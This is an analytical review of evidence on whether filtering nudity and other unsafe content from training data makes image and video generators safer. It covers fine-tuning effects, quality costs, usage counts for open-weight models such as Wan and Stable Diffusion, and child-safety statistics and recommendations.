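Developers usually fine-tune a generator on attractive examples before they release it. In *No Safe Dose*, this undid much of the benefit of filtering, although all four classifiers had passed every picture in the fine-tuning set. The set, called Alchemist, contains about 3,000 images selected for their appeal. These are the unsafe output rates before and after:

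| Contamination rate in pretraining | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 25.3% | 8.7 |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 26.6% | 6.0 |
| 5% | 25.5% | 29.9% | 4.4 |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 32.2% | 5.8 |

The team points out that the pools stayed in the same order and that the gap between the cleanest and the dirtiest narrowed only from 9.8 to 6.9 points. But the useful comparison for a developer is between the original pool and its filtered version, and that gap shrank from 4.0 points to 1.3. About two thirds of the benefit disappeared, and what remains is so small that it may be partly due to chance.

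The fine-tuning was extreme, with more than 1,600 passes through the 3,000 images, but a shorter version with about 80 passes raised the filtered model's rate by the same 8.7 points. The rate for the model with SafeCLIP rose by 9.4 points, from 9.2% to 18.6%, so it kept most of its advantage over the standard encoder.

The fine-tuning set contained nothing unsafe, so the team thinks fine-tuning made the model better at realistic pictures in general, including those people seek with adversarial prompts. If so, any method that improves a generator could make it produce unsafe output more often, and safety tests run after pretraining would be a poor guide to the safety of the released model.

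Other studies have found a similar effect in models that were trained on the unwanted content and then put through unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it no longer generates some concept. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, applied unlearning to two versions of Stable Diffusion. After fine-tuning on seemingly unrelated images, the models could generate some of the unlearned concepts again. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) reports that a few fine-tuning steps or a few images can be enough to bring suppressed content back, and that the effect is stronger when the new images resemble that content. The cause is probably different from that in filtered models, because unlearning may only hide what a model has learned, whereas a filtered model never learned it.

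Better methods may resist this for longer. *Video Deepfake Abuse* mentions a 2025 unlearning method for diffusion models that withstood up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on NSFW material and still allowed the model to learn from harmless images.

### The cost in quality

In *No Safe Dose*, removing the flagged images barely changed the quality of the generated images. The Fréchet inception distance, the image counterpart of the Fréchet video distance, went from 27.9 without filtering to 28.1 with it (lower is better). The CLIP score, which measures how well images match their prompts, went from 0.260 to 0.261. The score from ImageReward, a model trained on human preferences, went from −1.19 to −1.23. A large loss of quality was unlikely because the filter removed only one image in 80.

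Removing more can be costly. Sundara Rajan and colleagues chose 11 categories to suppress in CC12M, a collection of about 12 million captioned web images. Six covered weapons, protected characters and artworks, and children; the other five were harmless and served as a test. A vision-language model assigned 38% of the images to at least one category. These are the results for the same generator trained with and without those images, and for a third version described below:

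| Training | Restricted content produced on request | DPG-Bench | PRISM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 56.4% | 84.2 | 5.59 |
| Without the restricted images | 5.9% | 79.3 | 4.79 |
| All images, with a detachable part | 13.3% | 82.3 | 5.02 |

The two benchmarks measure how well images match detailed prompts, and the researchers had removed every prompt that involved a restricted category. The model trained on the reduced pool was worse at counting objects and at giving each object the right properties. The smaller number of images is unlikely to be the main reason, since cutting the pool from 8 million to 1 million caused no such loss in *No Safe Dose*, though that test used cruder measures. The removed images probably also taught the model things like lighting, poses and how people hold objects.

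Filtering also reduced the unwanted content by about 90% here, compared with 20% in *No Safe Dose*. Weapons and famous characters have a specific, recognisable look, so a model can't easily assemble them from other parts. The filter also removed 30 times as large a share of the data.

In the third version, Sundara Rajan and colleagues kept the restricted images but tried to store what the model learned from them in separate weights, which the developer deletes before release. A language model splits each caption into two, one naming the restricted object and one describing the rest of the scene. Each goes to its own set of weights in the network's attention layers, which link words to parts of the picture. This recovered more than half of the loss on DPG-Bench and about a quarter on PRISM-Bench, but the model produced restricted content more than twice as often as the one trained without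 restricted images.

Neither Chen and colleagues' result nor that of *No Safe Dose* shows that removing nudity makes a generator better. Chen and colleagues got slightly better VBench scores from the video clips with the lowest NSFW scores, but they discarded two thirds of a mostly harmless collection, whereas *No Safe Dose* removed only the 1.2% of images that a classifier labelled unsafe.

### Stable Diffusion and the drawing of bodies

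Users often complain that a generator trained without nudity can't draw bodies properly. The complaint dates from the second generation of Stable Diffusion. The first generation was trained on unfiltered images. Version 2.0 used a strict filter to remove nudity and sexual acts, and version 2.1 used a looser one.

Filtering seems to have reduced nudity in these models. In *Selective Amnesia* (2023), NudeNet detected 295 exposed female breasts in pictures from version 1.4 and 154 in pictures from version 2.1, for the same 4,703 prompts. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024) found less sexually explicit output from 2.1 than from 1.5 on explicit prompts, though 2.1 still produced some. But according to *Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation* (2023), even the strict filter of version 2.0 reduced sexual output only slightly. The second generation also had a new text encoder, which can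 change the unsafe output rate by itself, so these comparisons can't isolate the filter's effect.

Stability AI confirmed part of the complaint about bodies in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), writing that the filter for 2.0 had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset". For 2.1 it loosened the filter to reduce false alarms, continued training from 2.0 and reported better anatomy and hands. This suggests that anatomy had suffered from the loss of pictures of clothed people rather than the loss of nudity. It fits the finding that LAION's classifier, which Stability AI used, wrongly flags many ordinary pictures of women. But 2.1 also had more data and more training, and either could have improved the anatomy.

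Users made the same complaint about Stable Diffusion 3 Medium in 2024. PetaPixel's *Stable Diffusion 3 AI Makes Eldritch Body Horror Abominations* (2024) shows generated people with grotesquely malformed bodies, which some users blamed on the removal of nudity from the training data. The Decoder reported that the model had particular trouble with people lying on grass and with poses that were rare in the training data. A shortage of images of people lying down would explain the trouble with that pose even if the lack of nudity did no harm in itself, although an NSFW filter could well have caused the shortage.

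None of the controlled experiments measured anatomy. The general quality scores in *No Safe Dose* average over all kinds of pictures, so they could miss a modest rise in malformed limbs, just as the general score in the study of children missed the changes to mothers and playgrounds. The nudity the team removed was also only about 0.3% of the pool. A fair test would train one generator on a pool without nudity and another on a pool without an equal number of randomly chosen pictures of clothed people, then have human judges count the malformed bodies each one produces.

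Filtering nudity has not made newer generators safer overall. *No Safe Dose* ran its prompts on 17 open-weight image models released between October 2022 and early 2026 and found that the unsafe output rate rose by about 6 points a year. Nudity stayed roughly level, while hate and self-harm increased most steeply. This may be because developers filter for little besides nudity, or because newer models are better at depicting whatever a prompt describes.

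### What may not carry over to video

Most published methods for reducing unsafe output from video models change the finished model instead of its training clips. *FOMO* (2026) describes a way to make a video generator unlearn nudity in 50 training steps while preserving the rest of the scene. *VideoEraser* (2025) describes an add-on that lowered the pornography score of the video model AnimateDiff from 90% to 29%, and its violence score from 76% to 43%, as judged by GPT-4o. These results show that developers can reduce unsafe video after training, but they don't measure how much safer a model would be if developers had removed unsafe clips beforehand.

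The finding about proportions is the most likely to hold for video, since video models also learn to reproduce the mix of their training pool. Its exact form is less certain, because a clip can be unsafe for only one second out of ten. If the share of unsafe frames is what matters, saying that 1% of a pool's clips are unsafe could greatly overstate the problem. It might not overstate it at all if one unsafe second is enough to teach the model the content.

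The generators in *No Safe Dose* also started from random weights, so the researchers controlled all of their training data. Many video models instead start from an existing image generator and retain what it learned, so the benefit could be smaller than 4 points even if the video clips are perfectly clean.

Video models could be worse or better than image models at recombining harmless material into unsafe content. To show a violent or sexual act, a video model must learn the movement as well as the appearance, and the movement may be rare in harmless footage. But boxing, wrestling and dance contain much of it, and filters for unsafe content are not meant to remove them. The image experiments cannot test for harm that comes only from the order of events.

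Fine-tuning probably matters at least as much for video as for images, because video developers routinely finish training on a small set of attractive clips. The rates after fine-tuning, 25.3% with filtering and 26.6% without, may therefore be a better guide to how a released video model behaves than the rates after pretraining. They apply only to generation from text, not to image-to-video generation, where the user supplies the first frame.

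## How are released models used, and does their filtering show in it?

People who make sexual videos with AI mostly use a few open-weight models, above all Alibaba's Wan, whose developers report filtering its training data for NSFW content. Stable Diffusion 2, an image generator trained on filtered data, has very few NSFW derivatives, but it has few derivatives of any kind, so filtering may not be the reason. Usage also depends on how good, popular and adaptable a model is, and nobody has yet separated these effects from those of the training data.

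### Counting search hits

For *Video Deepfake Abuse*, researchers picked ten open-weight families of video models, each with more than 10,000 monthly downloads on Hugging Face in October 2025. The next month they searched for each family's name on six Reddit forums, three for general AI art and three for NSFW material. They also counted adapted models and finished videos on a large model-sharing platform. For each family they calculated

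$$R=\frac{n/N}{s/S}$$

where $n$ is the family's number of NSFW hits, $N$ is the number for all ten families, and $s$ and $S$ are the same counts for SFW ("safe for work") hits. A ratio above 1 means that the family has a larger share of the NSFW hits than of the SFW hits.

| Model family | Share of SFW hits, Reddit | Share of NSFW hits, Reddit | Ratio, Reddit | Ratio, adapted models | Ratio, videos |
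|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 15.8% | 40.1% | 2.54 | 1.50 | 1.04 |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 24.0% | 45.5% | 1.90 | 0.89 | no data |
| HunyuanVideo | 8.7% | 6.0% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 1.48 |
| LTX-Video | 10.9% | 0.5% | 0.04 | 2.33 | 0.17 |

The other six families had ratios below 1 wherever the team could count them. The researchers describe all four families in the table as disproportionately NSFW, but only Wan is above 1 on every measure. LTX-Video's ratio ranges from 0.04 to 2.33, so it depends far more on where the team looked than on the model's training data.

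The three measures give different results even for Wan. It accounted for 94% of the NSFW videos on the sharing platform, but also for 91% of the SFW ones, because nearly everybody there used it.

The ratio also doesn't show how much of a model's use is NSFW. With Wan's ratio of 2.54, about 20% of its hits would be NSFW if the Reddit searches had found 1,000 NSFW and 10,000 SFW hits in total, but 72% would be if the two totals had been equal.

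A Reddit hit is any post that matches the search, whether or not it contains a video made with the model. Some search terms were ambiguous, including "Wan", "SVD" and "Cosmos". For example, a picture of the night sky called "Cosmos" on a general art forum could count as an SFW hit for NVIDIA's Cosmos model. Old posts also stay searchable, which may be why Stable Video Diffusion, from 2023, had more Reddit hits than Wan but far fewer adapted models on the sharing platform.

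The team was studying the harm of sexual images of real people made without their consent. It had ethical and legal reasons not to search for these images directly, so it counted NSFW use in general, assuming that this tracks the harm. The counts therefore include legal videos of fictional adults.

Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, came closer to counting the abuse. They collected 8,203 videos from an anonymous forum over 41 days in early 2026. They manually checked 200 and found that more than 98% of those were AI-generated sexual content. They attributed 66.5% of the videos to Wan, and about 60% of the videos showed people who weren't celebrities.

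This is better evidence that abusers favour Wan, though it comes from one forum and relies on software to identify the source model. It doesn't show that Wan is unusually suited to abuse, because if Wan also made 91% of harmless videos, as on the sharing platform, 66.5% would be less than its usual share.

Closed models can contribute too. *Video Deepfake Abuse* reports a Reddit ratio of 0.58 for Grok Imagine, a closed generator that xAI deliberately allows to produce some sexual content. (In the same comparison, the ratios for Wan and Stable Video Diffusion are 1.39 and 1.04, about half those in the table, and the paper doesn't explain why.) Soon after the team collected its data, users began misusing Grok's image editor on a large scale. Cui and colleagues cite an estimate of 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children.

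### Three generations of Stable Diffusion

The strongest usage evidence in favour of filtering comes from image models. Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion 1 on largely unfiltered web images and used an NSFW filter for version 2. It published no details about NSFW content in the training data of SDXL, the next generation. The researchers behind *Video Deepfake Abuse* counted the derivatives of each on the sharing platform. The last column here follows from their figures:

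| Version | NSFW-tagged derivatives | Ratio of NSFW to SFW derivatives | Implied SFW derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | 37,075 | 0.49 | about 75,700 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | 186 | 0.20 | about 930 |
| SDXL | 19,015 | 0.69 | about 27,600 |

Finished images show the same pattern. Three explicit search terms returned 128 hits for version 2, more than 179,000 for version 1 and at least 300,000 for SDXL.

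Version 2's lower popularity accounts for much of the difference. It has about 200 times fewer NSFW derivatives than version 1, but also about 80 times fewer SFW ones. At version 1's ratio of NSFW to SFW derivatives, version 2 would have about 460 NSFW derivatives alongside its 930 SFW ones. It has 186, which is 59% fewer.

But the filter may have made version 2 unpopular. Some Reddit users wrote that people had abandoned it because it couldn't generate NSFW content. Others complained that it was also poor at depicting celebrities and imitating artists' styles, and the filter had removed many ordinary pictures of people. The filter could explain nearly all of the 99.5% gap in NSFW derivatives between versions 1 and 2 if it drove users away, but at most the 59% if they left for other reasons.

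Changes in architecture, such as version 2's new text encoder, could have had a similar effect. Adapters made for version 1 also didn't work with version 2, so anyone who switched had to give up a large collection of them. This gave even users with no interest in nudity a reason to stay with version 1.

SDXL is not independent evidence that unfiltered training data leads to NSFW use. The researchers have no description of its training data, and they infer that Stability AI went back to training on NSFW content partly from the rise in NSFW use. SDXL's ratio is also 40% higher than version 1's, so the ratio can change considerably even without a known change in filtering.

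The fall in usage is also far larger than the drop of about a fifth in unsafe output that filtering produced in *No Safe Dose*. But if two models are free, most users will choose the one that is slightly better at what they want. A modest filter could therefore lead nearly all of a model's NSFW users to switch while making the model only slightly safer.

### One sentence about Wan

Wan appears to point the other way. *Wan*, the paper by Alibaba's developers, describes NSFW filtering in one sentence, which says that an internal safety model scores all the training data and that inappropriate content is filtered out based on the scores. The paper doesn't give a cut-off, an error rate or the share of data this filter removed. *Video Deepfake Abuse* reports that Alibaba didn't reply to its request for details.

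Those researchers conclude that the filter doesn't seem to have been a strong safeguard. The filter may have missed many unsafe clips or used a lenient cut-off. It may also have worked well until users fine-tuned the model on the kind of material the filter had removed. The sharing platform hosts thousands of adapters for NSFW video, and the usage counts don't separate the original model from its adapted versions. Wan's quality may also help explain the NSFW use, since people who want realistic video will put more effort into adapting a good model than a poor one. An unfiltered Wan might have attracted even more NSFW use, but no such model exists for comparison.

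### What developers disclose

The same researchers read the technical reports and licences of all ten video model families:

| Model family | NSFW filtering of training data | Tests of NSFW capability | Licence terms on non-consensual sexual images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | one sentence | none reported | none |
| Stable Video Diffusion | none reported | none reported | two sections |
| HunyuanVideo | none reported | none reported | one bullet point |
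| LTX-Video | none reported | none reported | none |
| SeedVR2 | none reported | none reported | none |
| CogVideoX | unspecified, by email | unspecified, by email | none |
| AnimateDiff-Lightning | none reported | none reported | two bullet points |
| Stable Virtual Camera | none reported | none reported | two sections |
| Cosmos | none reported | attempts to elicit sexual content and child abuse material | one sentence |
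| Mochi 1 | none reported | none reported | none |

None of the developers mentioned unlearning, other safety training after pretraining, or a staged release. Licence terms do little to restrict how open-weight models are used, because developers have no practical way to enforce them on people who run a model at home.

A developer listed as "None reported" may still have filtered its data or tested its model. Only CogVideoX's developers answered the researchers' emails, and they said they had done both. The search also covered only English documents, though several of the developers are Chinese. We don't know whether eight of the ten families were filtered, so we can't use the table to check whether filtered models attract less NSFW use.

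Some video developers disclosed a little more in 2026, including the unsafe categories that Team Visko screens for and the classifier used for *Kairos*. Runway, a closed developer, says in *Our Approach to Child Safety* that it takes deliberate steps during model development to reduce the risk of abuse. *Haste Makes Waste?* reports that developers of image generators also usually disclose little about their training data.

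Tests of what a model can do after someone fine-tunes it for harmful use are even rarer. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies only one leading open-weight model whose developer reported such tests before release, OpenAI's language model gpt-oss. Testing an open-weight video generator without fine-tuning covers only the version that determined abusers are least likely to use.

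### When the user's picture fills the gap

Stability AI built Stable Video Diffusion on Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose training images had gone through an NSFW filter. The video model still had 46% of the NSFW hits on Reddit and only 24% of the SFW hits. Its ratio for adapted models is below 1, so the pattern is uncertain, but it doesn't suggest that filtering the image generator's training data protected the video model from NSFW use.

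One possible reason is that users supply a picture for the model to animate. If the picture already shows nudity, the model has to generate much less of it. This is an inference, because neither usage study compares text-to-video with image-to-video generation.

Cui and colleagues found that abusers typically start from an innocent picture and a text prompt. The picture supplies the person's face and surroundings, but the model still has to generate the nudity and the sexual act, which is a reason to doubt that the picture explains everything. The model may have learned to generate these from unfiltered video clips or user fine-tuning, or it may combine what it learned from harmless material. Stability AI reported no NSFW filtering of the clips used for Stable Video Diffusion.

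Filtering can still make abuse harder if abusers mostly start from non-explicit pictures, but it would help much less against someone who starts from an explicit one.

### AI videos of child sexual abuse

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that works to find and remove child sexual abuse material online, assessed 13 photorealistic AI videos of such abuse in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos* reports that 65% of the 2025 videos were in Category A, the most severe under UK law, compared with 43% of criminal videos made without AI. AI videos were about 5% of the 63,682 criminal videos IWF assessed in 2025.

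The share was smaller among still images. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* gives 4,586 AI images out of 449,298, or 1%. In October 2026 IWF announced that it had found more AI images in the first half of the year than in all of 2025. *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026 already exceed* (2026), a report by the news site bdnews24, gives the number as 6,310. That is 38% more than the 4,586 still images, so the half-year figure apparently leaves out video.

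The rise from 13 videos to 3,443 is too large to come from a minor change in detection, but the exact growth rate means little because the starting number is so small. The totals also depend on where analysts look and which reports they receive. IWF doesn't break its counts down by generator, so they can't show whether models with filtered training data produce less of this material.

Its analysts describe two ways around a filter. Offenders train and share models of known victims, which adds material that the original developer may have left out. Some websites also make abusive videos from a single picture of a child.

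### What child-safety groups ask for

An ordinary NSFW filter doesn't meet the main recommendations for protecting children. Thorn, a US non-profit that develops technology against child sexual abuse, published *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) with the group All Tech Is Human and several AI companies. It gives developers guidance on development, deployment and maintenance. For training data, Thorn asks developers to avoid sources known to carry a risk of abuse material, then to detect, remove and report any that remains.

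Detecting child abuse images takes two tools. Software compares each file's digital fingerprint with those of known images, but it can't find an image that nobody has recorded yet. A classifier looks for new images, which go to human reviewers. Thorn warns that generic adult-content filters may miss signs specific to child abuse, including in crudely made material.

Thorn also asks developers to keep material about children separate from adult sexual content in images, video and audio, to stop a model from combining the two. Developers can do this by removing the adult content, the material about children, or both. Cretu and colleagues found that removing children from image data was difficult and had side effects, so removing adult content probably has fewer drawbacks for a general video generator.

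Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* commits the company to removing and reporting abuse material and to separating depictions of children in the same way. Runway says its approach closely follows Thorn's principles. Neither statement includes figures that outsiders could check, such as how many files the company removed or how much its detector misses.

### Does one developer's filter matter?

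Many people already have unfiltered models on their computers, and developers can't recall them, so sceptics can argue that filtering a new model only sends users to an old one. Stable Diffusion 2 supports this view because it lacks the NSFW derivatives and images that exist in large numbers for version 1 and SDXL. The comparison shows that a filter can reduce the use of one model, but not that people made fewer sexual images overall.

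Fine-tuning gives sceptics a second argument. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, which mainly concerns language models, warns that an attack on a model that resists thousands of steps of fine-tuning may still take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Only one person has to carry out the attack, because everyone else can download the resulting model. Cui and colleagues studied a forum and found that a small group of active producers sustained it, with one person posting 780 items. When the sharing platform banned models of real people in 2025, users copied more than 5,000 of these models to another host.

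*Video Deepfake Abuse* rejects what it calls the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument. Many perpetrators are teenagers with little technical skill, so a small obstacle may stop them even if it wouldn't stop an expert. The paper compares this to online piracy, where one analysis found that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14%, although determined users could still find it. The paper also argues that early choices have lasting effects. LAION-5B appeared in March 2022, researchers found child abuse material in it in December 2023, and a cleaned version followed in August 2024, but models trained on the original remain in common use.

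The piracy comparison fits the removal of abusive models from sharing platforms better than it fits training-data filtering. Removing those models makes every user's search harder, much as hiding piracy links does. A training-data filter mainly creates work for the first person who adapts the model. If platforms host the adapted version, a teenager faces hardly any of that obstacle. Filtering and platform moderation therefore depend on each other. *No Safe Dose* notes, however, that in an open-weight release a filter lasts longer than a prompt or output check.

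Both sides make an assumption about how many users would switch. If a model accounts for a share $m$ of abusive videos, and users would make a fraction $s$ of those with another model anyway, then making the first model useless for abuse reduces the total by

$$m\,(1-s)$$

Cui and colleagues attribute 66.5% of the videos to Wan. If a filter made Wan useless for abuse, the total would fall by 33% if half of those videos moved to other models, and by 7% if nine tenths did. For a model with a 2% share, the total could fall by at most 2%. These figures are upper limits, because no real filter makes a model useless for abuse. Nobody has measured $s$, the fraction that would move, but it is probably lower when the filtered model is much better than the alternatives. Stable Diffusion 2 was not much better than version 1, so users could go back and lose little. The developer of the best open-weight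 video model can therefore reduce the total far more than the developer of the tenth best.

That developer also has the most users to lose. Stability AI faced a backlash over version 2, and a company that is alone in filtering may lose users to a competitor that doesn't filter. Legal duties that also apply to competitors could reduce this disadvantage. IWF notes that UK law doesn't require companies to test their models before release. In April 2025, Arkansas passed a law that lets its attorney general sue the developer of an image generator used for deepfakes if the developer lacked reasonable safeguards.
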